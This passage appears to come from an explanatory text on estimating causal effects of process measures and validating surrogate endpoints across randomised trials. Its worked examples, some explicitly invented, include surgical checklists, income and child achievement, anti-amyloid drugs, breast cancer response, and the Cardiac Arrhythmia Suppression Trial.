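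Suppose a completed checklist directly lowers a patient's risk by 2 points. It also leads teams to hold a briefing in half of the operations that would otherwise have had none, and a briefing lowers risk by 6 points. The total effect of completion is 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 points. A regression that includes both processes can at best give 2 for completion, because it compares programmes that changed completion by different amounts but briefings by the same amount. A hospital that used this estimate to decide whether to require the checklist would count less than half of the benefit.

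Reardon and Raudenbush show algebraically that in this case, if the other assumptions hold in a stronger form, an analyst can still estimate the direct effect of each process, but not the total effect of a process that works partly through another. The stronger form requires, for example, that hospitals where the checklist prompts many extra briefings are not also the ones where briefings work unusually well.

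Moving to Opportunity, an experiment in five US cities that offered randomly chosen families vouchers to move to other neighbourhoods, illustrates the difficulty. Researchers used differences between the cities to separate the effect of neighbourhood poverty from the effect of using a voucher. But families' neighbourhoods could change only if they used the voucher, so voucher use led to the change in neighbourhood poverty. The analysis could go wrong if, in cities where voucher users reached much less poor neighbourhoods, they also moved further from relatives and friends who had helped them. Some of the harm from losing that help would then look like an effect of living in a less poor neighbourhood.

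### When the process changes most where it works best

Even if programmes work only through completion, the effect of completion may differ between hospitals. The slope can still equal the average effect, but only if these differences are unrelated to how much each programme raised completion. Reardon and Raudenbush use *compliance* to mean how much a person's process responds to the treatment, and the error that arises when compliance and effect are related is known as *compliance-effect covariance bias*.

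The last column of the four-trial table shows this error. The effect of completion is 3 points in the trial that raised completion least and 6 points in the trial that raised it most, with an average of 4.5 across the trials. A line fitted with an intercept has a slope of 7, which is higher than the effect in any trial. When the programmes' effects on completion are spread symmetrically, as they are here, the error is the average of those effects multiplied by the rate at which k rises with P, or 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points. A line through the origin has a slope of 5.3, which is closer to 4.5 but still too high.

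This pattern can arise even when all four hospitals have identical patients and staff. A modest programme may change what teams do only in routine operations, where the checklist has little to prevent, while a more ambitious one also reaches emergencies. Suppose that, in every 100 patients, completion benefits the first 10 a programme reaches by 3 points, and the next three groups of 10 by 5, 7 and 9 points. The averages among all patients reached are then 3, 4, 5 and 6 points, as in the table. The slope of 7 is the average of 5, 7 and 9, which is the average benefit to the patients whom the larger programmes reached and the smallest did not. An analyst would be wrong to take it for the average benefit of completion.

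The correlation can also go in the opposite direction and hide a real benefit. If every 100 additional completed checklists prevented 12, 6, 4 and 3 complications in the four trials, complications would fall by 1.2 per 100 operations in each trial. The line with an intercept would be flat, even though completing the checklist helped patients in all four trials.

Reardon and Raudenbush note that data can sometimes refute the independence assumption but can never confirm it. If the process works better where it changes more, the dots will follow a curve instead of a straight line. In the last column, successive 10-point rises in completion prevent another 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 complications. But a straight line accounts for 98% of the variation, so ordinary chance errors would hide the curve. The intercept isn't a reliable warning either. Here it is −0.5, which seems to show that the programmes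 cause harm by some other route, even though they have no direct effects. Errors are even harder to predict with several processes, because the estimate for one process also depends on how the effects of the others vary between sites.

### Chance errors on both axes

So far we have assumed that the trials measure both effects exactly. In practice, chance will sometimes put more of the careful teams in the programme group. These teams complete the checklist more often and also have fewer complications for other reasons, so the trial will overstate both the rise in completion and the fall in complications. When more of them end up in the control group, the trial will understate both. The two errors are correlated because both effects are estimated from the same participants, and these correlated errors pull the slope towards the confounded comparison that randomisation was meant to avoid.

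Suppose completing the checklist lowers a patient's risk by 5 points everywhere, but patients with completed checklists have a risk 12 points lower than that of other patients in the same group of a trial. Suppose also that each estimated effect on completion has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With many trials spread out like the four in the table, the variance of the true effects on completion is 125 and the variance of the chance errors is 25. Chance therefore accounts for one-sixth of the variation along the horizontal axis, and the slope of a line fitted with an intercept is a weighted average, five-sixths of 5 plus one-sixth of 12, or 6.2.

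A line through the origin does better because it also uses the programmes' average 25-point increase in completion. The weight on the confounded comparison falls to 1/31, and the slope is 5.2. An intercept therefore protects against a constant direct effect but makes the slope more sensitive to chance errors.

Reardon and colleagues show that two-stage least squares generally gives the confounded comparison a weight of about 1/F, where F is a standard measure of how large the effects on the process are relative to their chance errors. F is 31 in the example. Larger trials increase F and so reduce the bias from confounding, but compliance-effect covariance bias approaches its full size as F grows. Reardon and colleagues also found that when the process works differently at different sites, the usual standard errors are much too small, so the estimate looks more certain than it is.

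An analyst with individual records can make the two errors independent by splitting each trial's participants at random and estimating the effect on completion from one half and the effect on complications from the other. The remaining error still flattens the slope. If the standard errors in the example stayed at 5 points, the slope with an intercept would be 4.2 instead of 5. The analyst knows how much of the variation is due to chance, so they can correct the slope by dividing 4.2 by five-sixths. Correcting it without splitting the participants requires the covariance between the two errors, which published reports seldom include.

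Reardon and colleagues developed two estimators that address the other problem, the correlation across sites between how much the intervention changes a process and how much that process affects the outcome. Neither estimator corrects for direct effects. In simulations, both usually performed better than two-stage least squares and ordinary regression when F was above 10. Reardon and colleagues also applied them to the Reading First data and to a class-size experiment in Tennessee.

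### Family income and children's achievement

Children in richer families do better at school, but their parents also differ in education, health and much else. In *Does Money Really Matter?*, Duncan, Morris and Rodrigues (2011) tried to isolate the effect of income using trials that were not designed to study it. They combined seven randomised studies of welfare and antipoverty policies in the United States and Canada, which tested 16 combinations of programme and site. The studies covered 10,238 children in 9,113 families, mostly headed by single parents. The children were aged two to five when their parents entered the studies, and researchers assessed their achievement two to five years later through tests and reports from parents or teachers.

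Here the process measure is family income, the outcome is achievement and the individual is a child. All the programmes aimed to move parents from welfare into work, but some also topped up the earnings of parents who found jobs. These supplements raised family income by nearly $1,500 a year on average. The other programmes increased employment about as much but changed income much less. Duncan and colleagues could therefore compare effects on income with effects on achievement, which they expressed in standard deviations. The table shows seven of the 16 results.

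| Programme and site | Effect on annual income | Effect on achievement (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sufficiency Project, New Brunswick | +$1,916 | 0.125 (0.054) |
| Self-Sufficiency Project, British Columbia | +$1,609 | 0.112 (0.050) |
| New Hope, Milwaukee | +$1,630 | 0.034 (0.066) |
| Minnesota Family Investment Program, rural | +$1,630 | −0.013 (0.093) |
| Training-first programme, Atlanta | +$398 | 0.101 (0.056) |
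| Family Transition Program, Florida | +$137 | 0.112 (0.063) |
| Jobs-First GAIN, Los Angeles | −$1,047 | 0.000 (0.157) |

The estimate from all 16 results was that an extra $1,000 a year raised achievement by 0.052 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.016. A conventional regression on the same children gave only 0.006. Chance errors shared by the two axes don't explain the gap, because with an F statistic of about 16 they would have pulled the estimate only slightly, and towards the regression's figure.

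Direct effects are a more serious concern. At 0.052 per $1,000, the extra income in Florida would account for less than 0.01 of the 0.112 gain in achievement. Chance could explain the rest, but the Florida programme also helped parents find child care, which might have benefited children whatever their parents earned. To address this problem, Duncan and colleagues repeated the analysis without programmes that subsidised child care or required mothers to take part in education. The estimate rose slightly, to 0.060 (standard error 0.019), or about one point on an IQ-type scale. They considered this estimate less biased.

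The remaining programmes still changed how much mothers worked and whether they received welfare, so Duncan and colleagues added working hours and welfare receipt as further processes. The estimate for income was then 0.062 (standard error 0.035) when they used differences between sites, and 0.003 (standard error 0.043) when they used differences between types of programme. They concluded that the effect of income was largely independent of changes in work and welfare. The first estimate supports that conclusion, but the second doesn't, and neither is precise enough to be conclusive.

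Reardon and Raudenbush criticise this analysis for treating the three processes as parallel. Hours worked clearly affect income. The income measure also included welfare payments, and earning more can end a family's entitlement to them, so it isn't clear which process comes first. They add that the effect of income may have varied with local wages. A programme might raise income most where wages are high, but child care and good schools may also cost more there, so each extra dollar would do less for a child. The slope would then understate the average benefit.

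These trials are better evidence than the conventional regression that income matters, because parents' education or health could not have determined which group they joined. They are weaker evidence that $1,000 has an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, because the families were poor and the extra money often came with a job. Duncan and colleagues caution that cash without a work requirement might have different effects.

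### Amyloid and cognition

Amyloid is a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Pharmaceutical companies have developed many drugs to remove it or stop the body from making it, hoping to slow the loss of memory and other mental abilities. Most of the early trials failed to show a benefit, but many were small, and a failed trial could mean either that removing amyloid doesn't help or that the drug didn't remove enough.

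Ackley, Zimmerman and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of reductions in amyloid levels on cognitive change in randomized trials*, combined 14 trials of eight drugs to estimate how reducing amyloid affects cognition. The process measure was the amount of amyloid on a brain scan, and the outcome was the change in a patient's score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test marked out of 30. For each trial, they estimated how scores would have changed if amyloid had stayed the same, so that differences between trials in patients or length would not affect the slope relating change in score to change in amyloid. They then pooled the results, assuming that a given reduction in amyloid has the same effect whichever drug produces it.

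The most effective drugs lowered amyloid by 0.2 to 0.3 units on the scale used for the scans. According to the pooled estimate, a reduction of 0.1 units improved scores by 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.1. A reduction of 0.3 units would therefore improve scores by about 0.1 points, or 0.37 at the upper end of the interval. For comparison, patients with a gene variant that increases the risk of Alzheimer's lost 0.7 to 1.3 points more each year than other patients. Ackley and colleagues concluded that anti-amyloid drugs were "not a viable strategy" for preventing or treating the disease.

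The exclusion restriction requires that the drugs affect cognition only by lowering amyloid. If they also harmed cognition in some other way, the harm could hide a benefit from lowering amyloid. Ackley and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the harm would have to cancel the benefit almost exactly. That is a good argument against a large benefit, but it is less convincing against a small one, which a modest side effect could hide.

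They couldn't obtain data from 20 of the 34 trials that seemed eligible. They argued that companies would have published good results, so the absence of these trials probably made amyloid reduction look more effective than it is. They also lacked the covariance between the errors in the two effects, though their simulations suggested that this mattered little. And the trials could not rule out a benefit that takes years to appear or occurs only in patients treated very early.

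The result was also sensitive to new evidence, because some of the drugs had barely changed amyloid and so their trials provided little information about the slope. Ackley and colleagues tested this by adding a hypothetical trial in which a high dose lowered amyloid by 0.30 units and improved scores by 1.4 points, and a low dose had half of each effect. The pooled estimate tripled to 0.094, and the confidence interval no longer included zero. There was already a hint that such a trial was possible, because one trial of the antibody aducanumab had shown a statistically significant benefit from lowering amyloid, using another measure of cognition. But with so many trials of similar drugs, one might succeed by chance.

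Newer antibody trials changed the estimate. In *Estimated effects of amyloid reduction on cognitive change*, Ackley, Wang and colleagues used these trials to update a range of starting beliefs about whether removing amyloid helps. They found that people who began with quite different expectations should now conclude that removing amyloid has a small cognitive benefit, which they should weigh against the side effects and cost. The 2021 confidence interval already allowed for a small benefit, so the newer trials are stronger evidence against the claim that the drugs were not viable than against the 2021 estimate.

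A patient deciding whether to take one of these drugs needs to know its total effect, including any harm unrelated to amyloid. The trials of that drug measure its average total effect without assuming an exclusion restriction. The slope across drugs is more useful to researchers deciding whether to develop another treatment that removes amyloid.

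## Predicting the outcome of a new intervention from a process measure

A hospital choosing between two checklist programmes may only want to know whether a programme that raises completion will also reduce complications, not whether completing the checklist itself protects patients. If the programmes that raise completion most also hire the most nurses, the rise in completion will predict the fall in complications even if the nurses cause the entire fall.

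Predicting the outcome of a new intervention from a process measure is a weaker claim than a causal one and needs fewer assumptions. In one set of invented trials in the previous section, completion lowered the complication rate by 5 points, but the slope across trials was 7 because programmes that raised completion more also had larger direct effects. The slope overstates the effect of completion, but it is the right figure for predicting the outcome of the next programme of the same kind. If that programme raises completion by 25 percentage points, complications will fall by the predicted 1.75 per 100 operations.

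An analyst can test this prediction with trial averages without committing the ecological fallacy, because the prediction is about the average effect in a new trial. Researchers are more tempted to make the opposite mistake, where they show that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes and conclude that any treatment that improves the surrogate will improve the outcome.

### Individual-level and trial-level association

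The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test in 1989 that needs only one trial. A surrogate passes if, once an analyst knows its value for a patient, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't improve the prediction of the outcome. Other researchers turned this test into a measure called the "proportion explained", the share of the treatment's effect that disappears after adjustment for the surrogate. But it isn't a true proportion, and in data from two ovarian cancer trials it was 134%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 195%.

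Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) give that example in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. They propose two measures instead, both of which use data from several trials. Each is an R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for.

*Individual-level association* is the link between surrogate and outcome among participants. To measure it, the analyst takes each participant's surrogate and outcome values and subtracts the averages for that participant's trial arm. The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between the two sets of differences. It measures how well a participant's surrogate predicts the same participant's outcome under a given treatment.

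*Trial-level association* is the link between effects. Let P_j be the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial j and Q_j its effect on the outcome. In the simpler of two versions that Buyse and colleagues give:

trial-level R² = Cov(P, Q)² / (Var(P) × Var(Q))

For a new trial that has measured only the surrogate, the prediction and its uncertainty are:

predicted Q = average Q + [Cov(P, Q) / Var(P)] × (new P − average P)

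variance of the prediction error = Var(Q) × (1 − trial-level R²)

The second formula leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted line and in the new trial's estimate. Even without that uncertainty, typical prediction errors at an R² of 0.75 are half as large as the spread of effects between trials.

Buyse and colleagues applied both measures to four ovarian cancer trials, with 1,194 patients in total, that tested whether adding adriamycin to two other drugs prolonged life. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the outcome was survival. Four trials were too few, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave 50 units, some with as few as two patients. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89.

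The 0.94 is weaker evidence than it looks because each hospital's two estimated effects come from the same patients, so their chance errors are correlated, as they were in the trials of checklist programmes. If adriamycin had worked equally well at every hospital, the estimates would still have varied by chance, and their R² would have been about 0.89, the same as among patients. A model that separates chance from true differences between hospitals gave an R² of 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.098 instead of 0.017.

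Predicting the effects in the two smaller trials from the hospitals in the two larger ones is a more direct test. On a logarithmic scale, the predicted effects on survival were 0.17 and 0.10, and the observed effects were 0.14 and 0.03. The predictions were reasonably close, but their standard errors, 0.13 and 0.20, were too large to tell from the surrogate whether the treatment worked.

### How large an effect on the surrogate is enough

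The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the 95% prediction interval for the effect on the outcome excludes zero. A treatment with a smaller effect on the surrogate could plausibly have no effect on the outcome.

Suppose that, in a great many large trials of checklist programmes, complications fall by 0.07 per 100 operations for each percentage point that a programme adds to completion. The programmes' true effects scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the prediction interval extends about 1 complication either side of it. A programme that raises completion by 10 points should prevent 0.7 complications per 100 operations (interval −0.3 to 1.7), and one that raises it by 20 points should prevent 1.4 (0.4 to 2.4). The surrogate threshold effect is 14 points, because 0.07 × 14 is about 1, the distance the interval extends below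 the line.

The threshold depends on the number of trials. If the analyst had only four trials, with rises of 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, and estimated the same line and scatter, the prediction interval would include zero for every rise up to 40 points.

Trial-level R² depends on how much the rise in completion varies between trials. The line and scatter in this example give an R² of 0.71 if the rises are spread evenly from 10 to 40 points, but only 0.21 if they are spread evenly from 20 to 30. A given rise predicts the outcome equally precisely in both cases, so cut-off values for R² are hard to defend. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care publishes such values, which *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls arbitrary.

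The model is also harder to fit when the trials are similar. In simulations by Buyse and colleagues with the same small differences between trials, the software failed to reach a solution in 56% of datasets with ten trials and 2% of datasets with 50.

### Complete response in breast cancer

Some patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery. If a pathologist then finds no invasive cancer in the tissue removed from the breast and the lymph nodes of the armpit, the patient has had a *pathological complete response*. Drug developers would like to use this response as a surrogate for survival, because they can measure it within months, while differences in survival take years to appear.

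*Pathological complete response and long-term clinical benefit in breast cancer* (Cortazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) pooled the records of 11,955 patients from 12 trials. About 18% had a complete response, and these patients died at roughly a third of the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.42). For deaths, relapses and progression combined, the hazard ratio was 0.48 (0.43 to 0.54). The association was stronger in some aggressive types of cancer.

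Cortazar and colleagues then plotted each treatment's effect on the frequency of complete response against its effect on long-term results in ten randomised comparisons. The R² was 0.03 for deaths, relapses and progression combined (95% interval 0.00 to 0.25) and 0.24 for deaths alone (0.00 to 0.70). A treatment's effect on complete response was therefore a poor predictor of its effect on long-term results, even though complete response strongly predicted an individual patient's results.

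These comparisons were a weak test, however, because in most of them the two arms differed by only 1 to 11 percentage points in complete response. Suppose that a drug raises complete response by 5 points, and that each additional responder's risk of dying within five years falls from 25% to 10% (invented figures). Deaths would fall by only 0.75 per 100 patients, while the standard error in a trial with 500 patients per arm would be about 2.6. Cortazar and colleagues adjusted for chance errors, but ten comparisons with such small differences provide little information about the relationship.

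The exception was the NOAH trial, in which adding the drug trastuzumab raised complete response from 15% to 35%. After five years, the share of patients alive without a relapse or progression was 13 percentage points higher with trastuzumab. Some patients also received the drug after surgery, which could account for part of the benefit. Cortazar and colleagues think a drug that greatly increases complete response is reasonably likely to improve survival, but the evidence for this view is little more than this trial and the association among patients.

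Studies of other cancers have found the same gap. For lung cancer, *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer* reports a trial-level R² of 0.10 from 12 trials, though the differences between arms were again small. The evidence from rectal cancer is more discouraging. In *Pathologic Complete Response and Survival in Rectal Cancer*, the more intensive treatments raised the odds of a complete response by 46% on average, but the hazard ratio for death was 0.98 (0.92 to 1.05), and the effects on complete response and death were not correlated across trials.

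Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) explain in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* how a surrogate can predict patients' outcomes but not the effects of treatments. A patient with a less dangerous tumour may be more likely both to respond to treatment and to survive, even if the response itself does not improve survival. A treatment may also affect survival directly, for example through a lethal toxicity that increases with the dose and cancels the benefit of the extra responses.

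Doctors can also weaken the link by using the surrogate to decide who gets extra treatment. Suppose that a complete response lowers a patient's risk of relapse from 30% to 10%, and that a new drug raises the response rate from 20% to 40% (again invented). The new drug then reduces the relapse rate from 26% to 22%. But if doctors give patients without a complete response extra treatment that cuts their risk to 15%, the relapse rate is 14% with the old drug and 13% with the new one. A complete response still lowers a patient's risk, but the new drug's advantage shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1.

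According to Buyse, Saad and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts complete response as grounds for accelerated approval of a drug but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. This is a sensible way to use a surrogate with no demonstrated trial-level association, provided the later evidence arrives.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce premature beats. In the 1980s doctors could suppress these beats with drugs such as encainide and flecainide, which the Food and Drug Administration had approved for their effect on heart rhythm. Nobody knew whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths.

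The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. The investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients to find one that suppressed each patient's premature beats. They succeeded in 1,727 patients, or 75%, and randomly assigned only these to receive the drug or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already improved on the surrogate.

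*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs were meant to prevent, totaled 33 in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo.

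The trial could not show whether premature beats were harmless signs of a damaged heart, or whether they did cause deaths but the drugs did more harm than suppressing the beats did good. Doctors could decide whether to prescribe encainide or flecainide to similar patients without knowing which was true, but they needed to know which patients the trial's result applied to. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied the result too widely, to people with forms of heart disease that the trial did not study.

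### How a drug can raise the surrogate and worsen the outcome

In the heart trial, a direct effect of the drugs could explain the deaths. But a drug that works only through the surrogate can also do harm on average, even if raising the surrogate never harms anyone. In this invented example, a high surrogate is desirable.

| Share of people (invented) | Surrogate without the drug | Surrogate with the drug | Outcome without the drug | Outcome with the drug |
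|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Low | High | Bad | Bad |
| 20% | High | Low | Good | Bad |
| 40% | Low | Low | Bad | Bad |
| *High surrogate or good outcome, overall* | 20% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

Before anyone takes the drug, the surrogate looks like a perfect predictor, because everyone with a high value has a good outcome and everyone with a low value has a bad one. The drug doubles the share of people with a high value but eliminates good outcomes. It raises the surrogate in people whom this can't help and lowers it in the only people whose outcomes depend on it.

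Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is good for the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse on average. They showed that this can happen even when the surrogate meets several of the accepted statistical criteria. The causal calculation from the previous section fails here too, because the drug moves some people's surrogate in the wrong direction. Dividing the change in good outcomes (−20 points) by the change in the surrogate (+20 points) gives −1, which would mean that a high surrogate changes everyone's outcome from good to bad.

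*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- In each arm, people with a higher surrogate do at least as well as people with a lower one.
- The treatment makes high values of the surrogate at least as common as they would otherwise be.
- Among people with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment do better than those who did not.

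The invented drug meets the first two conditions but not the third, since a high surrogate goes with a good outcome only in people who haven't taken it. To check the third condition, researchers need outcome data from people who have taken the drug, which a surrogate is supposed to make unnecessary. They can instead assume that a new drug will behave like earlier ones. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites recent work by Hsiao and colleagues on what happens to the paradox when such assumptions partly fail.

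Even if a treatment's average effects are all favorable, it may harm some people. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) construct an example in which the treatment lowers nobody's surrogate and a higher surrogate harms nobody. Good outcomes rise by 3 percentage points, and the surrogate passes Prentice's test. Yet the treatment turns a good outcome into a bad one for 23.5% of people, through its direct effects on the outcome. The researchers compare this to warfarin, which prevents strokes but can cause fatal bleeding.

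Ma and colleagues also prove a limit on the share of people harmed when the surrogate has only two values and the treatment works solely through it. That share can't exceed the share whose surrogate the treatment lowers plus the share whom a higher surrogate harms. For the invented drug, the limit is 20% plus zero, which equals the share harmed. But a trial would show only that 20% of people had a high surrogate without the drug and 40% with it, so the share whose surrogate the drug lowered could be anything from zero to 20%.

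### What a high trial-level R² supports

Agencies that decide whether health systems should pay for a treatment often grade the evidence for a surrogate. According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, they give most weight to trial-level association, less to association among individuals and least to biological plausibility. A high trial-level R² justifies predicting the average effect of another treatment of the same kind in similar patients receiving similar care. It doesn't show whether the surrogate causes the outcome or which patients will benefit.

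Such predictions can save years. In HER2-positive early breast cancer, Buyse, Saad and colleagues report a trial-level R² of 0.85 (95% interval 0.67 to 1.00) between effects on survival without a relapse and effects on overall survival, based on eight trials with 21,480 patients. It took about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for 20% to die. However, the analysis left out one trial that didn't fit the pattern. A company planning the next trial would want to know why that trial differed, because its own drug could be another exception.

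The relationship can also weaken as medicine changes. In advanced colorectal cancer, ten trials with 1,744 patients gave an R² of 0.98 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.00) between effects on the time to progression or death and effects on survival. At that time, patients whose cancer progressed had few other drugs available. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients gave an R² of 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68). Buyse, Saad and colleagues suggest that better treatments after progression may have weakened the link. An analyst with only the early trials would have had no statistical warning of the change.

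A new kind of intervention may fall outside the relationship for a similar reason. Suppose that all the invented checklist trials tested training programmes, and that a hospital now installs software that prevents an operation from starting until someone has ticked every box. Completion rises by 40 percentage points, so the line predicts 2.8 fewer complications per 100 operations. If completing the checklist itself lowers the risk of a complication by 5 percentage points, and the rest of the benefit in the trials came from the training, the software will prevent 2 per 100. If teams tick the boxes without carrying out the steps, it will prevent none. The prediction interval runs from about 1.8 to 3.8, which includes a benefit of 2 but not the possibility of no benefit, because it reflects only how much the training programmes differed from one another.

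## Checking against individual records: checklists, clinics and injury prevention

Most of the checklist figures so far have been invented, but the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist is real. It has 19 items, split into three spoken checks before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some researchers have compared hospitals before and after they introduced it, and others have compared patients whose teams completed it with patients whose teams didn't.

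### Surgical checklists

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The study had no control group, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

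Their process measure was whether the team took all of six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. If the programme had worked only through this increase, the whole fall of 4 complications per 100 patients would have occurred among the extra 22.5 patients. Their risk would have had to drop by almost 18 percentage points, but the average patient's entire risk was only 11%. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from something else, perhaps the team briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure.

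In Ontario, checklists spread quickly because the provincial government made hospitals report their use. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals, using records of more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82% (odds ratio 0.97, 0.90 to 1.03). These figures are compatible with a moderate reduction in deaths, but not with a halving.

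Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. The Hospitalist covered an editorial on the study by Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. If real use rose by only half as much as reported, the effect of actually using a checklist would be about twice the difference that Urbach and colleagues found. Because nearly every hospital reported the same rate, a plot of reported checklist use against complications would have been useless.

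In 2012, van Klei, Hoff and colleagues asked whether the benefit came from completing the checklist or from greater awareness of safety. They studied 25,513 adults who had surgery at a Dutch university hospital. After the hospital introduced the checklist, the adjusted odds of death were 0.85 times what they had been before (95% interval 0.73 to 0.98), close to the Ontario figure. They then grouped the later patients by how much of the checklist their teams had completed. The odds ratio was 0.44 (0.28 to 0.70) for patients with a fully completed checklist, 1.09 (0.78 to 1.52) for those with a partly completed one and 1.16 (0.86 to 1.56) for those with none.

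Even if the checklist did nothing, patients who had it completed could die less than half as often as other patients, because emergency patients are more likely to die and may be less likely to have it completed. Before Ontario's hospitals adopted checklists, about 4.5% of emergency patients died, and the overall figures imply that about 0.2% of patients with planned operations did. The table applies these risks to 10,000 operations, with invented completion rates of 60% in emergencies and 83% in planned surgery.

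| Type of operation | Checklist fully completed | Checklist not fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Planned (0.2% die) | 7,500 operations, 15 deaths | 1,500 operations, 3 deaths |
| Emergency (4.5% die) | 600 operations, 27 deaths | 400 operations, 18 deaths |
| *All* | 8,100 operations, 42 deaths (0.52%) | 1,900 operations, 21 deaths (1.11%) |

Patients with a completed checklist die less than half as often, although the checklist makes no difference to anyone.

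Van Klei and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, which should remove some of this bias. But "emergency" covers both a broken ankle and a burst artery, and a team is more likely to skip the checklist for the burst artery. A bad outcome can also cause an incomplete checklist, because the team may never reach the final check if the patient dies on the table or is rushed to intensive care. That would fit the finding that partly completed checklists showed no benefit, but so would a real effect, if teams that complete every item are also the ones that carry out the steps properly.

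One remedy is to study only urgent patients and find out why their teams skipped checklist items, as Gama, Backman and Oliveira (2022) did in *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality*, a study of urgent bowel operations at a hospital in Ottawa. The comparison is more trustworthy if staff skipped items because they had run out of forms than if they skipped them because the patient was bleeding.

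Comparing facilities instead of patients raises the problems described in earlier sections. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of Ethiopian health facilities, found that adherence was associated with significantly fewer deaths around the time of surgery. This finding appears to be based on counts of facilities, not patients. Deaths occurred at 23 of the 135 facilities that used the checklist (17%) and at 13 of the 30 that didn't (43%). A facility that performs more operations is more likely to have at least one death, and the facilities without checklists may also have lacked many other resources.

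### Quality measures in clinics and hospitals

Insurers and governments also rely on process measures, often to decide how much to pay doctors or which hospitals to recommend. *Association Between Clinical Practice Group Adherence to Quality Measures and Adverse Outcomes* (Gilstrap, Chernew and colleagues, 2019) examined five measures in 652,258 Americans with diabetes at 886 practice groups. The measures included how many patients had their cholesterol tested, how many took statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) and how many had their blood sugar under control. The outcomes were hospital admissions for diabetes and for heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

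The correlations across practice groups were weak. The strongest, between blood sugar control and admissions for diabetes, was −0.109. Some were also implausible as effects of treatment. Groups that prescribed more statins had slightly more admissions for heart attacks and strokes (0.043), which statins help to prevent, and fewer admissions for diabetes (−0.077), which they don't treat.

Gilstrap and colleagues also predicted whether each patient would be admitted to hospital. Patients had 11% lower odds of admission if their practice group's cholesterol testing rate was 10 percentage points higher, and 6% lower odds if its rate of statin use was 10 points higher. (The paper's text gives these figures for statin use and cholesterol control, but its table of estimates implies that they are for testing and statin use.) The outcome was recorded for each patient, but the process measure was still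 the practice group's rate, so the figures don't compare patients who took statins with patients who didn't. Adjusting for patients' age and illnesses removes some differences between groups, but the estimate still mixes the effect of a patient's own treatment with everything else about the practice. Testing can prevent an admission only if somebody acts on the result, so its larger figure suggests that a high testing rate is partly a sign of a well-organised practice.

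The same pattern is starker in French hospitals. *Hospital quality measures* (Ngantcha, Le-Pogam and colleagues, 2017) compared five process measures with death rates adjusted for the mix of patients. The strongest association was with how often staff recorded a patient's weight within two days of admission. If the association is extrapolated from weighing no patients to weighing all of them, mortality within 60 days would be about half as high (rate ratio 0.51, 95% interval 0.39 to 0.67). Weighing patients helps staff to detect malnutrition, but it is hard to believe that it halves deaths. The share of heart attack patients sent home with four recommended drugs had no significant association with mortality, and the estimate was in the direction of higher mortality (3.17, 0.90 to 11.13). Ngantcha and colleagues cite a 2007 review of 51 relationships between care and mortality, in which 51%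 went in the expected direction, 31% showed no association and 18% went in the opposite direction.

Comparing each hospital with itself over time removes differences that stay fixed, such as its location. In *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators*, Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues (2021) compared Dutch hospitals both with themselves over time and with one another, using public figures from 2011 to 2018 on hip replacement, breast cancer and bowel cancer. They asked, for example, whether hospitals that gave more hip patients antibiotics on time had fewer deep infections. In the table, "Expected" means that better care went with better outcomes.

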